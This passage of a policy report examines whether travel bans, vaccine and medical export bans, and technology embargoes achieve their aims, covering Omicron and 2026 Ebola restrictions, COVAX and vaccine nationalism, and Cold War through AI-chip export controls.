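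Omicron had already spread beyond southern Africa. Dutch scientists later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report. Belgium's first known patient had come from Egypt, which was not on the travel ban lists. Bans on southern Africa could not stop infections arriving from other places, and the American ban did not apply to US citizens. If such gaps let in half of the infected travellers, a ban would have delayed Omicron's spread by only about three days, since cases doubled roughly every two to three days. Britain removed all 11 countries from its list on 15 December, when Omicron was spreading widely at home, and the United States lifted its ban on 31 December.

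A government that knew little about a fast-spreading variant had some reason to want even a few days' delay, for instance to give more booster doses. But the same reasoning applied to travellers from Europe once the variant appeared there, and Britain and the United States did not ban them. Think Global Health cited the bans as an example of travel restrictions imposed without an adequate health rationale or international coordination. The bans also hindered research. Tulio de Oliveira, who led the South African team that identified the variant, warned that the loss of flights could leave his laboratories short of the chemicals they needed to track it.

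### Do bans discourage early reporting?

South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill at detecting variants. Such treatment could lead the next government to delay reporting. Suppose officials find a cluster of cases with a one in five chance of becoming a serious outbreak, and early foreign help would save the country $300 million if it does. Reporting at once is then worth $60 million on average. If the report also brings a travel ban that costs the country $100 million, the government does better to wait until it is sure, although its neighbours lose valuable time. If the neighbours instead relied on screening and quarantine that cost the country $40 million, reporting at once would be worthwhile.

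The logic is sound, but there is little direct evidence of how often governments act on it. South Africa is evidence against a strong effect. When it announced the variant later named Beta in December 2020, Britain and other countries promptly restricted travel from there. Eleven months later, its scientists still reported Omicron within days of recognising it. But South Africa has independent scientists who publish quickly, and a ministry that controls all the laboratories could more easily delay a report. Successful concealment also leaves no record, so researchers can mostly study only cases in which a government reported an outbreak or was caught hiding one. China hid the first SARS outbreak before other countries had imposed any bans over it, so fear of restrictions was at most one motive among several.

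A ban may do harm before there is anything to report, by making governments less willing to look for threats. A health ministry can decline to pay for more genetic sequencing without breaking any reporting rules, and nobody abroad will know what the sequencing would have found.

### Ebola in 2026

An Ebola epidemic in 2026 again left governments to choose between travel bans and milder measures. The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda declared outbreaks of the Bundibugyo type on 15 May, and WHO declared an international emergency two days later. The virus spreads through the blood or other bodily fluids of an infected person, so health workers have a better chance than with COVID-19 of finding everyone a patient may have infected. ICAO (2026), the UN's civil aviation agency, noted that the virus doesn't spread through the air or casual contact, and passed on WHO's advice not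 to close borders.

Governments still closed their borders to travellers from the region. Within days the United States restricted visitors from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan, according to Scientific American's *U.S. bans travel from three African countries as Ebola outbreak spreads* (2026). By June it was urging other countries to impose restrictions too, according to Euronews' *WHO Europe chief urges fans to enjoy World Cup* (2026). The United Arab Emirates and Mauritius barred travellers from the same three countries that month. In July Canada barred only foreigners who had been in the DRC, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa to temporarily ban foreign nationals travelling from Congo over Ebola risk* (2026).

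Mauritius's Ebola restrictions show how hard it can be to justify a ban under Article 43. The country admitted its own citizens and foreign residents from the affected countries if they spent 21 days in quarantine, but turned other foreigners away, according to Xinhua's *Mauritius limits entry of foreigners following Ebola outbreak* (2026). If quarantine is safe enough for a returning citizen, it looks like a reasonably available alternative for a visitor. Mauritius would have a good reason for the ban if it had too few quarantine rooms for everyone.

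Uganda had reported its outbreak openly. In Kampala in June, WHO's director-general said the restrictions hurt the country's economy while doing little to stop the disease, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). By late July, Uganda had gone a month without a new case and had finished monitoring all 836 known contacts. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, asked Washington to take Uganda off its list, arguing that countries that report early deserve recognition and support, according to Xinhua's *Africa CDC urges U.S. to remove Ebola-related entry restriction on Uganda* (2026). The outbreak officially ended on 27 August, after 20 confirmed cases and two deaths.

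But Uganda restricted its neighbour as well. In May it suspended direct flights to and from the DRC and halted bus and boat crossings for four weeks, according to EMPHNET's *Ebola outbreak*. In October, after two travellers who had passed through Uganda tested positive in Kenya and Nigeria, it barred people who had been in the DRC from transiting and required every traveller to fill in a contact-tracing form, according to Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026). At least one of the two was known to have been in the DRC, so a ban based on travel history might have stopped that person where a ban on direct flights would not. The danger of imported cases was real, even if Africa CDC's scientific advisers saw little or no benefit in travel bans. Kenya's imported case led Saudi Arabia to restrict travel from Kenya, and in November Africa CDC called for an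 urgent review of that measure, according to allAfrica's *Africa CDC Stands With Kenya* (2026).

The amended Regulations, in force since 19 September 2025, did little to restrain any of these governments. They added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", which WHO did not declare for Ebola. The negotiators considered tighter limits on travel bans but changed only the procedure for complaints. A country hurt by a ban could already ask for talks with the government that imposed it. It can now also ask through WHO's director-general, who may help the two sides reach a solution, and what they share stays confidential unless they agree otherwise. A new committee of member states will discuss how well the Regulations work, but it cannot penalise anyone. Eleven countries, including the United States and Canada, rejected the amendments, although the duty to justify a ban was already in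 the 2005 text.

### What would settle the question

No government will close its border at random as an experiment, but better records could replace much of the guesswork. If countries tested all arrivals for a time and sequenced the viruses they found, researchers could trace which local outbreaks began with a traveller and which would have happened anyway. Governments that expect to lift restrictions could lift them at different airports on different dates, agreed in advance. Comparing those airports would show how much a ban adds to quarantine and testing, a comparison that Article 43 calls for and that was seldom possible in the studies of 2020.

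Researchers could test whether bans discourage reporting by measuring how long each government took to report an outbreak after it began. They can often estimate the start date later from the virus's mutations. They could then see whether governments that had suffered a ban became slower to report than similar governments that had not. Cases first detected in travellers abroad would help reveal outbreaks that a government missed or hid. WHO already receives governments' reasons for their bans, at least from those that comply. If it published them all with dates, anyone could check which bans rested on evidence and how long they stayed in place after the evidence stopped supporting them.

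## Do export bans protect the countries that impose them?

In early 2020, many governments stopped medical goods from leaving as they closed their borders to people. By 22 April, the World Trade Organization (WTO) had counted 80 countries and customs territories that had banned or limited exports because of COVID-19, mostly of masks, protective clothing, medicines and ventilators. Unlike a travel ban, which can keep some infections out, an export ban at first only changes who faces a shortage.

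### From masks to vaccines

Germany and France restricted mask exports in early March 2020, while Italy, a fellow member of the EU's single market, was pleading for help. The EU soon introduced a joint licensing system for exports to the rest of the world, and Germany lifted its own ban. In April the US government asked the manufacturer 3M to stop sending respirators to Canada and Latin America. 3M objected that other countries would probably retaliate and leave Americans with fewer respirators than before. Canada could have retaliated, since a mill in British Columbia made pulp for American medical masks and nurses from Ontario crossed the border every day to work in Detroit's hospitals. Within days, Washington agreed to let the Canadian shipments continue.

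Once vaccines became available, governments could put their own populations first, a practice called vaccine nationalism, without openly banning exports. *COVID‐19 pandemic, vaccine nationalism and counterfeit products* quotes Evenett and colleagues, who distinguish overt export bans from measures that are "less transparent but often equally effective". The United States never formally banned vaccine exports, but the Korean War-era Defense Production Act allowed it to require suppliers to fill government orders first. Hardly any vaccine made in the United States went abroad before the spring of 2021.

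The EU was more open about its restriction. From 30 January 2021, companies that had sold vaccines to the EU needed permission to export them, though shipments to most poorer countries were exempt. In March Italy blocked about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia, citing Europe's shortage and Australia's few infections. The blocked doses were enough to give two each to about 0.2 per cent of Italy's population. The EU approved nearly all other requests, and by October it had exported more than a billion doses.

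India's halt did much more harm abroad because the Serum Institute of India was the main early supplier to COVAX, the international vaccine-purchasing scheme. When infections surged in March 2021, the government held back the institute's exports, and COVAX warned poorer countries that up to 90 million doses would be late. India had a strong reason to keep the doses, as only about 2 per cent of its people had received a vaccine. A dose kept in the country in late March could protect someone by mid-April, before the wave peaked in early May. That reason was weaker by late October, when India had given its billionth dose, but deliveries to COVAX did not resume until the end of November.

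### How one ban can stop production elsewhere

Pfizer's vaccine required 280 materials and components from suppliers in 19 countries. A factory that lacks one filter or one ingredient can't finish a batch. If each of the 19 countries independently had a 2 per cent chance of stopping an export in a given month, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.98¹⁹, or about 32 per cent. The risk would be higher if one ban provoked another.

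Before India stopped its vaccine exports, the Serum Institute's American suppliers of bags, filters and other materials already had to fill US government orders first. In April 2021 the institute's chief executive publicly asked President Biden to lift what he called an embargo, and Washington soon released some supplies. Europe was vulnerable to similar restrictions. Britain received Pfizer doses from a factory in Belgium, but a factory in Yorkshire supplied that vaccine's lipids, the fatty molecules that carry its genetic material into cells. If the EU had cut off the doses and Britain had cut off the lipids, both would have had fewer vaccines.

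A ban can also reduce supply later by making new factories less profitable. Suppose a company makes 100 masks a day and sells 40 of them abroad. Banning exports immediately raises the home country's supply from 60 to 100. But if foreign sales would have paid for a second production line making 80 a day, total output would have risen to 180, and the home country's usual 60 per cent share would have been 108. The ban therefore increases home supply for the first weeks but reduces it once the second line would have opened. A government can avoid this loss by paying for the new line itself.

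Increased production ended the mask shortage. China made about half of the world's masks before the pandemic and kept most of its output at home in early 2020. Its factories increased production more than fivefold by the end of February, and the country exported more than 200 billion masks from March to December.

### Why rich countries bought outside COVAX

The founders of COVAX hoped to keep governments from competing for vaccine doses. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, ran the scheme with WHO and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a foundation that funds vaccine development. Richer countries would pay in advance for their own doses, and donors would pay for poorer countries' doses. COVAX planned to obtain 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough to protect the most vulnerable 20 per cent of people in every participating country, who would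 be vaccinated first.

COVAX offered the richer, "self-financing" countries insurance against backing the wrong vaccine. Suppose each candidate has a 40 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. A country with a single contract has a 60 per cent chance of getting nothing, while a pool of nine candidates reduces that risk to 1 per cent. But a country that can afford five contracts can reduce the risk to 8 per cent on its own. COVAX adds little security for that country, and the scheme's first doses would cover only a fifth of its population.

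COVAX also allowed its members to make separate deals, and most rich ones did. High-income countries, with 1.2 billion people, ordered more than 7 billion doses. The EU ordered 2.6 billion of these for 447 million people. Some of this was sensible hedging, because nobody knew in 2020 which vaccines would work. By mid-2021 regulators in Europe and North America had approved several, but governments released few of their surplus orders.

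Manufacturers had no duty to put COVAX first. Pfizer agreed to sell COVAX less than 2 per cent of its supply, and by November 2021 Moderna had promised 34 million doses and delivered none. Funding also came late. COVAX had $2 billion by November 2020 and did not reach $9.6 billion in pledges until the following June, by which time rich countries had bought most of the early production. In April 2021 it forecast 2.2 billion doses by the end of the year, but it delivered less than half of that. It shipped its billionth dose in January 2022 and nearly 2 billion in total before it closed at the end of 2023.

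African governments that tried to buy vaccines directly waited for most of 2021. Drug companies asked them to accept all liability for the vaccines and to pledge state assets as collateral. A factory in South Africa that packaged Johnson & Johnson's vaccine shipped millions of doses to Europe and North America while African orders went unfilled.

### The harm to countries that went without

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths by 8 December 2021, or 14.4 million if their epidemic model used only officially reported COVID-19 deaths. They fitted the model to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, then ran it again without vaccines, assuming that people would have mixed just as much. People would probably have been more careful without vaccines, so both figures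 may be too high.

Watson and colleagues also estimated how many lives were lost because countries missed their vaccination targets. Another 156,900 people would have lived if the 41 countries below COVAX's 20 per cent target had reached it, and 599,300 if the 96 countries below WHO's 40 per cent target had done so. The smaller figure is less than 1 per cent of all deaths that vaccines prevented. In low-income countries, however, meeting COVAX's target would have saved 45 per cent more lives than vaccines did there, and meeting WHO's would have more than doubled the number saved. The scenarios add doses without taking them from other countries, so they measure the harm of scarcity but not any loss to countries that might have given doses up.

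The date vaccination began mattered as well as the number of doses. In *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* (2023), Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues modelled 20 poorer countries up to October 2021. They estimated that vaccinating at the American rate would have prevented 54 to 94 per cent of COVID-19 deaths, depending on the country. Starting on the same day as the United States, with no more doses than the countries received, would still have prevented 6 to 50 per cent. Morocco, which began about two months after the United States, would have gained most from the earlier start because it had enough vaccine to protect many people before the Delta variant spread.

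A newer estimate of the lives saved by vaccines is far lower. HealthDay's *Study Estimates COVID-19 Vaccinations Prevented More Than 2.5 Million Deaths* (2025) reports that John Ioannidis and colleagues put the worldwide total at about 2.5 million up to October 2024, with a range from 1.4 to 4 million. If they are right, unequal access also caused fewer deaths than Watson and colleagues calculated. But 82 per cent of the people saved were vaccinated before they were first infected, which strengthens the case for getting doses to poorer countries early.

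In *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing on the COVID-19 pandemic*, Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022) modelled vaccine sharing among 152 countries. They kept the world's total supply fixed, so extra doses for one country had to come from another. They estimated that if countries had pooled all doses from the start of 2021 and shared them in proportion to each country's unvaccinated population, about 1.3 million fewer people would have died by the end of the year. Deaths would have been 39 per cent lower in low-income countries and 25 per cent lower in lower-middle-income ones.

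A study from the USC Schaeffer Center also found that equal sharing would have saved about 670,000 more lives between January and August 2021, but would have lowered the economic value of the vaccination campaign by $1.8 trillion. The researchers valued lives with estimates specific to each country or region, which are usually higher where incomes are higher, so sharing can save more people and still count as a loss. Because that result depends on a moral choice about how to value lives, it is poor evidence that hoarding was efficient.

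### Did hoarding also harm the hoarders?

In Moore and colleagues' model, full vaccine sharing would have raised deaths in high-income countries by 22 per cent if people there had not changed their behaviour. Keeping the vaccines therefore protected those countries, at least through 2021. If sharing had favoured the oldest people worldwide, deaths in high-income countries would have risen by only 16 per cent, because their populations are older, and deaths in low-income countries would have fallen by 30 per cent.

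In the model, sharing vaccines prevents more deaths if rich countries compensate for having fewer doses by relaxing other precautions more slowly. Total deaths worldwide by the end of 2021 then fall from 133 to 84 per 100,000 people, nearly three times the reduction without extra caution. Part of this improvement comes from the assumption that the virus becomes more contagious as the world's total infections rise. Delta never takes hold in the model while total infections stay below about 35 per cent of the population. But scientists found Delta in Indian samples from October 2020, before mass vaccination began anywhere, so sharing vaccines could not have prevented the variant from emerging, though it might have slowed its spread.

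In *Vaccine nationalism and the dynamics and control of SARS-CoV-2*, Wagner, Saad-Roy and colleagues (2021) studied the danger of variants by modelling two regions, one of which controls the vaccine supply and decides what fraction to give the other. When the regions have equal populations and transmission, sharing keeps total infections lowest or at least does not raise them. Sharing usually increases infections in the giving region at first, but may reduce the chance that a more contagious variant emerges and later reaches both regions.

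Whether sharing reduces that chance depends on which people the virus adapts fastest in. If it adapts mainly in people whose immunity from an earlier infection has faded, leaving a region unvaccinated is dangerous for everyone. If it adapts mainly in people whose vaccine protection has faded, and it spreads faster in the poorer region, fewer variants arise when the richer region keeps most of the doses. In one of Wagner and colleagues' examples, the virus spreads 20 per cent faster in the poorer region. Without travel or shared variants, the richer region does very well by keeping all the doses. When the model includes both, the richer region does far worse, but sharing equally would still give it slightly more infections over five years than keeping every dose.

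Trade gives a rich country another reason to share vaccines, since its factories need parts from countries where workers are ill. In *The Economic Case for Global Vaccinations*, Çakmaklı, Demiralp and colleagues (2021) modelled 35 industries in 65 economies, including one representing the rest of the world. In their model, governments lock down whenever infections exceed their hospitals' intensive-care capacity, and their trading partners then lose supplies and customers.

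The first version of the study gave much larger estimates than its July 2024 revision. *The Economic Case for Global Vaccination* (2021), a summary by the International Chamber of Commerce, whose research foundation supported the work, reported that rich countries could lose up to $4.5 trillion in a year and that funding global access would return 166 times the outlay. In the revision, world output falls by nearly 1 per cent if rich countries vaccinate only their own people, and they bear 15 per cent of that loss. If they also give away enough doses for a number of people equal to half their own population, they earn what Çakmaklı and colleagues call a 178 per cent return, based on $338 billion of losses and $190 billion of vaccine costs. Each dollar spent therefore brings back $1.78, a profit of 78 cents.

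Even that profit depends on how strictly governments lock down when hospitals fill up. India's government did not order another nationwide lockdown during the disastrous wave of 2021, although many states imposed their own. If lockdowns abroad had been fewer or milder, rich countries would have lost less trade and so gained less from preventing them.

The profit also goes to the rich countries as a group. A country that receives 30 per cent of the gains, roughly the United States' share in the first version, gets back only about 53 cents for each dollar it gives alone (0.30 × 1.78 = 0.53). The gift is profitable for that country only under an agreement in which the others pay too. Appeals to enlightened self-interest were therefore unlikely to persuade governments one at a time, even if the model is right.

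There is much better evidence that hoarding vaccines harmed poorer countries than that it harmed the countries that hoarded them. Rich countries probably saved lives at home by vaccinating their own elderly first. There is weaker evidence that they gained much by also vaccinating healthy young adults before sharing. In Moore and colleagues' simulations, most of the benefit abroad was lost if rich countries waited to share until everyone over 40 at home had two doses. Much more of it was kept if they shared once everyone over 65 had two doses. Suppose vaccinating 500 people over 65 saves one life, but it takes 50,000 vaccinations to save one life among healthy young adults. Moving a million courses from young adults at home to old people abroad would then save 2,000 lives abroad and lose 20 at home.

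### The defence of national priority

A government answers to its own voters, and many people think it owes them more than it owes foreigners. Few governments could have given away their first doses while their nursing homes were unprotected, and one that tried might have lost office to a party that would share nothing. This is a good defence of keeping doses at home in the first months, but it is less convincing for the second half of 2021. By the end of June the United States had enough vaccine for all its health workers and everyone over 65, while low-income countries had enough for only 12 per cent of their highest-priority groups.

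The more practical defence is that early national purchases created much of the supply. Under Operation Warp Speed, the US government signed contracts while trials were still under way and helped pay for factories to make vaccines that might not have worked. According to Jit, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-country collaboration in responding to global infectious disease threats*, the programme invested well over $10 billion in vaccines, treatments and tests, far more than multinational efforts such as CEPI. The EU's special research grants came to less than €1 billion by March 2021, though its member states also spent their own money.

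Companies would probably have built too little vaccine capacity if governments hadn't bought early. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* estimates that the capacity to make one early course of vaccine was worth $1,500 to society, while companies charged between $6 and $40 per course. A firm that receives such a small share of that value has little reason to risk building a second factory. Moore and colleagues keep supply fixed, so their simulations can't show what the world would have lost if governments had refused to buy early.

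The strength of this defence depends on how long the purchasing government keeps all the doses. Suppose a company would build capacity for 50 doses a month without early purchases and would sell half of them to other countries, which would receive 25 a month. With a rich government's money, it builds capacity for 100. If that government takes every dose for six months and none afterwards, the other countries get nothing for six months and then 100 doses a month. By month eight they have received 200 doses, as many as they would have had without the purchase, and from then on they are ahead. If the government stops after three months, once its elderly have their doses, the other countries catch up by month four.

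Early investment can thus help everyone, provided the investor does not keep priority access for too long, as often happened in 2021. The United States and European governments eventually gave away hundreds of millions of doses, but the Becker Friedman Institute notes that more than two years passed before everyone in the world who wanted a vaccine could get one. As defenders of the purchases argue, they paid for capacity that later served other people, but many of those people had already caught the virus by then.

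Governments could have attached conditions to their payments, such as requiring manufacturers to supply COVAX or license the technology to others. Many poorer countries wanted licensing, and in October 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on COVID-19 products. Supporters pointed to HIV drugs, whose price fell by 99 per cent after generic manufacturers began producing them. More factories in more regions would also have left poorer countries less exposed to any one government's ban. However, new manufacturers need months to learn a complicated process, and in 2021 they would have competed with existing ones for scarce filters and bags. Licensing would have helped most if the mid-2020 contracts had required it.

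Spare capacity built before a pandemic would ease the conflict more reliably. *How Can We Prevent a Resurgence of Vaccine Nationalism?* observes that vaccine nationalism peaked in 2021 and faded as production rose. In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan propose spending $60 billion up front on factories and stocks of inputs, and $5 billion a year after that. They expect future pandemics to cost the world more than $700 billion in an average year, so the plan would pay for itself even if it prevented only a small part of those losses. But countries without such factories would still need access to doses made elsewhere, which is why developing countries want the PABS annex to secure doses in advance.

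### Why scientists cooperated when governments did not

On 11 January 2020 the Chinese virologist Zhang Yongzhen allowed a colleague in Australia to publish the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus without waiting for official permission. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the next day. Jit and colleagues report that a higher share of scientific papers than usual had authors from more than one country in the first five months of 2020, and that American and Chinese scientists continued to work together while their governments quarrelled. More than 30 countries joined WHO's Solidarity trial, which tested treatments under a common plan.

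In *International Cooperation Failures in the Face of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Welsh writes that governments meanwhile "retreated inward". The reasons Welsh draws from earlier research include rivalry between the United States and China, weak international institutions, populist distrust of experts and nationalist pressure at home. The UN Security Council took months to pass a resolution on the pandemic. These pressures affect ministers much more than virologists, who win recognition by publishing first.

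The goods also differ, because a scientist who shares a sequence still has it, while a country that gives away a dose can't use it. This only partly explains what was shared, because companies kept their manufacturing methods secret even though they could have shared them and still used them. They expected to profit from being the only ones who could make the product. People kept sharing most reliably when they lost nothing by it and gained credit.

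Scientific cooperation had its own failures. The Solidarity trial had to clear separate administrative hurdles in each country. Many teams went on testing the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine after other trials had shown it did not work against COVID-19, because nobody had the authority to direct them to a more useful question.

### Records that could settle the matter

Customs agencies and manufacturers already hold much of the evidence on whether export bans help the countries that impose them. Researchers could compare weekly mask prices and hospital stocks in countries that banned mask exports with those in similar producing countries that did not. They could then check whether any early gain disappeared as suppliers retaliated or put off new investment. For vaccines, factory records would show which batches were late because an imported part was missing, and whether a foreign restriction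 was the cause.

If governments published their vaccine purchase contracts, along with the dates when each factory opened and each dose left the country, researchers could see how much capacity each purchase added and how long other countries waited for it. The effect of sharing on variants is harder to measure because nobody can observe the same pandemic with vaccines distributed differently. Wagner and colleagues' results depend most on their assumption about whether new variants arise mainly in unvaccinated people or in those whose protection has faded. Regular sequencing in countries with high and low coverage could at least show which is true.

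## Do technology embargoes slow a rival, and at what cost?

A technology embargo is meant to leave a rival with less, unlike a ban on vaccine exports. The United States used such embargoes long before it restricted AI chip exports, and four earlier attempts are old enough to judge.

### Atomic secrets and an ally

British scientists helped to design the first atomic bombs, and in 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed that their countries would keep working together after the war. Few members of Congress knew of the agreement when they passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946. The Act made almost all knowledge of nuclear weapons and reactors secret and barred American officials from passing it to any other country, including Britain.

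Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952. The Soviet Union, which Congress feared far more, had tested its first bomb three years earlier, helped by spies such as Klaus Fuchs, who had passed on designs from Los Alamos before the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act's embargo delayed Britain's bomb and cost the country a great deal of money, but it did little to slow the Soviet Union, which already had the secrets.

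The American embargo also held back knowledge about safety. In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale, in the north of England, caught fire while its operators were releasing energy that radiation had stored in its graphite. Radioactive iodine drifted over England and parts of mainland Europe. The operators had too few instruments and little American data on how graphite behaves, although the rush to make material for a hydrogen bomb was probably a bigger cause. Britain tested that bomb successfully a month later. By the time Congress let the exchange of secrets resume in 1958, Britain had built both atomic and hydrogen bombs without American help.

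### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

In 1949 the United States and its European allies set up CoCom, a committee in Paris that kept lists of goods its members would not sell to communist countries. It grew to 17 members and lasted until 1994. Any member could veto an exception, and together the members made nearly all of the world's advanced computers and machine tools.

In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, announced in 1964, and the first copies appeared around 1972. A country that copies finished machines trails by at least the time the copying takes, and by the 1980s American analysts commonly put Soviet computing five to ten years behind. Catching up was also expensive. In the late 1980s East Germany spent more than 500 marks to make a memory chip that sold elsewhere for about 5 West German marks. But Soviet factories had little reason to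 improve their products, even the kinds that the West sold them freely, so the Soviet Union would have trailed even without the CoCom embargo, though nobody can now measure by how much.

Some companies evaded the embargo. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied a Soviet shipyard with computer-controlled equipment for milling submarine propellers. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, though some quieter submarines had gone to sea before the equipment arrived. A National Academy of Sciences panel estimated in 1987 that export controls had cost the US economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. The $9.3 billion was about 0.2 per cent of national output, a modest cost if the embargo did hold back the Soviet army.

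### Weak encryption that outlived its purpose

For most of the 1990s, American companies could generally export encryption software only if its secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days using about 120 ordinary workstations. The limit was meant to let American intelligence agencies read foreign messages. How much they learned is still secret, but foreigners had alternatives to American software. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

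Washington dropped most of the limits in January 2000, but many web servers and browsers kept the weak "export" settings so that they could still work with old software. In 2015 researchers described two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited these settings. In both, an attacker who can intercept a connection alters its opening messages so that the two computers use a weak 512-bit key. A FREAK attacker could break such a key in less than half a day with about $100 of rented computing. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015) showed that Logjam, after a week of preparation, could break individual connections in about a minute, and that this exposed 7 per cent of the million most popular sites that used encryption. The limits had been meant to weaken foreigners' security, but the settings they left behind also put Americans at risk, and the National Security Agency's own public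 website was vulnerable to FREAK.

### Satellites as munitions

In the mid-1990s American satellite makers helped China investigate failed rocket launches, and members of Congress concluded that their advice had also made Chinese missiles more reliable. From March 1999 the State Department therefore licensed commercial satellites and their parts as munitions, and China could no longer launch any satellite that contained the controlled American parts. The French company Alcatel responded by designing a satellite without those parts, and Chinese rockets carried it. China also developed its own communications satellites and sold them to Nigeria and Venezuela.

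According to industry figures, American companies' share of worldwide revenue from making commercial satellites fell from about 63 per cent in the late 1990s to about 42 per cent in the mid-2000s. Companies blamed the rule, and in a 2007 government survey they attributed $2.35 billion of lost sales to it over four years. Critics point out that the telecommunications industry slumped in 2001 and that European makers were improving anyway. The market was also so small, at around 20 large satellites ordered a year, that losing four orders was enough to lower a country's share by 20 percentage points. The rule probably explains some of the decline, but satellites designed to avoid it are better evidence of its effect than market share is. In 2014 Washington moved most commercial satellites back to ordinary licensing but kept the ban on exporting them to China.

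CoCom's embargo remained effective for decades because its members controlled the supply of the technology they restricted. Capable foreign manufacturers also made encryption products and satellites, so American limits on those exports sent customers to them. Supporters of the AI chip controls believe that chips are more like the computers of the CoCom years, whose supply the members controlled.

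### What the chip controls limit

An AI chip contains pieces of silicon called logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed them data. The controls limit both, and the equipment used to make them.

American rules measure a chip's arithmetic speed by "total processing performance", or TPP, which is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Memory speed matters most when people use a finished model, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each new piece of text, and its logic dies sit idle until the data arrives.

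Very few companies make the essential parts. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. Extreme-ultraviolet machines took decades to develop and cost well over $100 million each, and customers buy only a few dozen a year, so a second manufacturer would struggle to recover its investment.

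Without these machines, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips, according to the research group Epoch AI. Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, can make up for this by using more silicon, but larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If a process leaves an average of one fatal defect per 5 square centimetres, the share of good dies with an area of A square centimetres is e^(−A/5), or 26 per cent at 6.65 square centimetres and 45 per cent at 4. Huawei switched from roughly the larger size to roughly the smaller in its 2026 chip, and Epoch AI thinks defects were the likely reason.

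### Four years of changing rules

| Date | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limited exports to China of powerful AI chips, parts for supercomputers and advanced chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Changed the performance test to catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned to comply |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | Issued the "diffusion rule", a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights |
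| April 2025 | Stopped sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip for China, then let them resume that summer |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule |
| January 2026 | Opened the way for sales of the much stronger H200 to China |
| November 2026 | Limited Chinese companies' rental of chips abroad, required licences for five more countries and formally withdrew most of the diffusion rule |

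Several of these changes followed from how companies adapted. The first rule applied to chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed its chips' connections and kept selling them. A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, replaced this test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) with limits on processing performance and on performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had limited processing power but fast memory, making it poor for training models but good for running them.

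Other changes reflected a disagreement in Washington about whether to sell at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for H200 licences with a review of each application. It covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Sellers must certify that the exports will not delay American orders, and they may send China no more than half as many chips of a given type as they ship to American users. An independent American laboratory must test samples before the chips are exported. Washington also put a 25 per cent tariff on the chips, as Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* notes. The tariff gave the government a financial interest in a trade it regarded as a security risk.

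Washington's rule of 16 November 2026 addressed a gap in earlier rules, which let Chinese companies that could not import a chip rent one in Malaysia. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will supply companies based in China with more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) combined, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is the output of only about 760 H100s. Data centres that already supply more have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, because officials think buyers there may pass the chips on to China.

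*China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports two exceptions to the rule. Chinese companies may still rent chips inside the United States, and they may use foreign data centres for systems that recommend content. The first exception makes sense if Washington's main concern is control, since it can cut off access to chips on its own soil at any time.

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay written before the rule, disputes the military argument for such limits on the grounds that no government would let its armed forces put sensitive data on computers abroad. Governments probably would refuse to run a military system abroad, but a company could train a general model in Malaysia, bring its parameters home and adapt it there for military use.

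### How far behind Chinese computing is

Satellite photographs offer some of the best public evidence of what the controls have done. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units on and around its buildings to estimate how much heat the buildings could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. They then estimated which chips each building held from what Huawei was selling about four months before it opened.

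Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger site has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s in operation, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world, and even the top of the range would be only about 12 per cent. Horinger is expected to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, which would still be far below what Colossus 2 has now.

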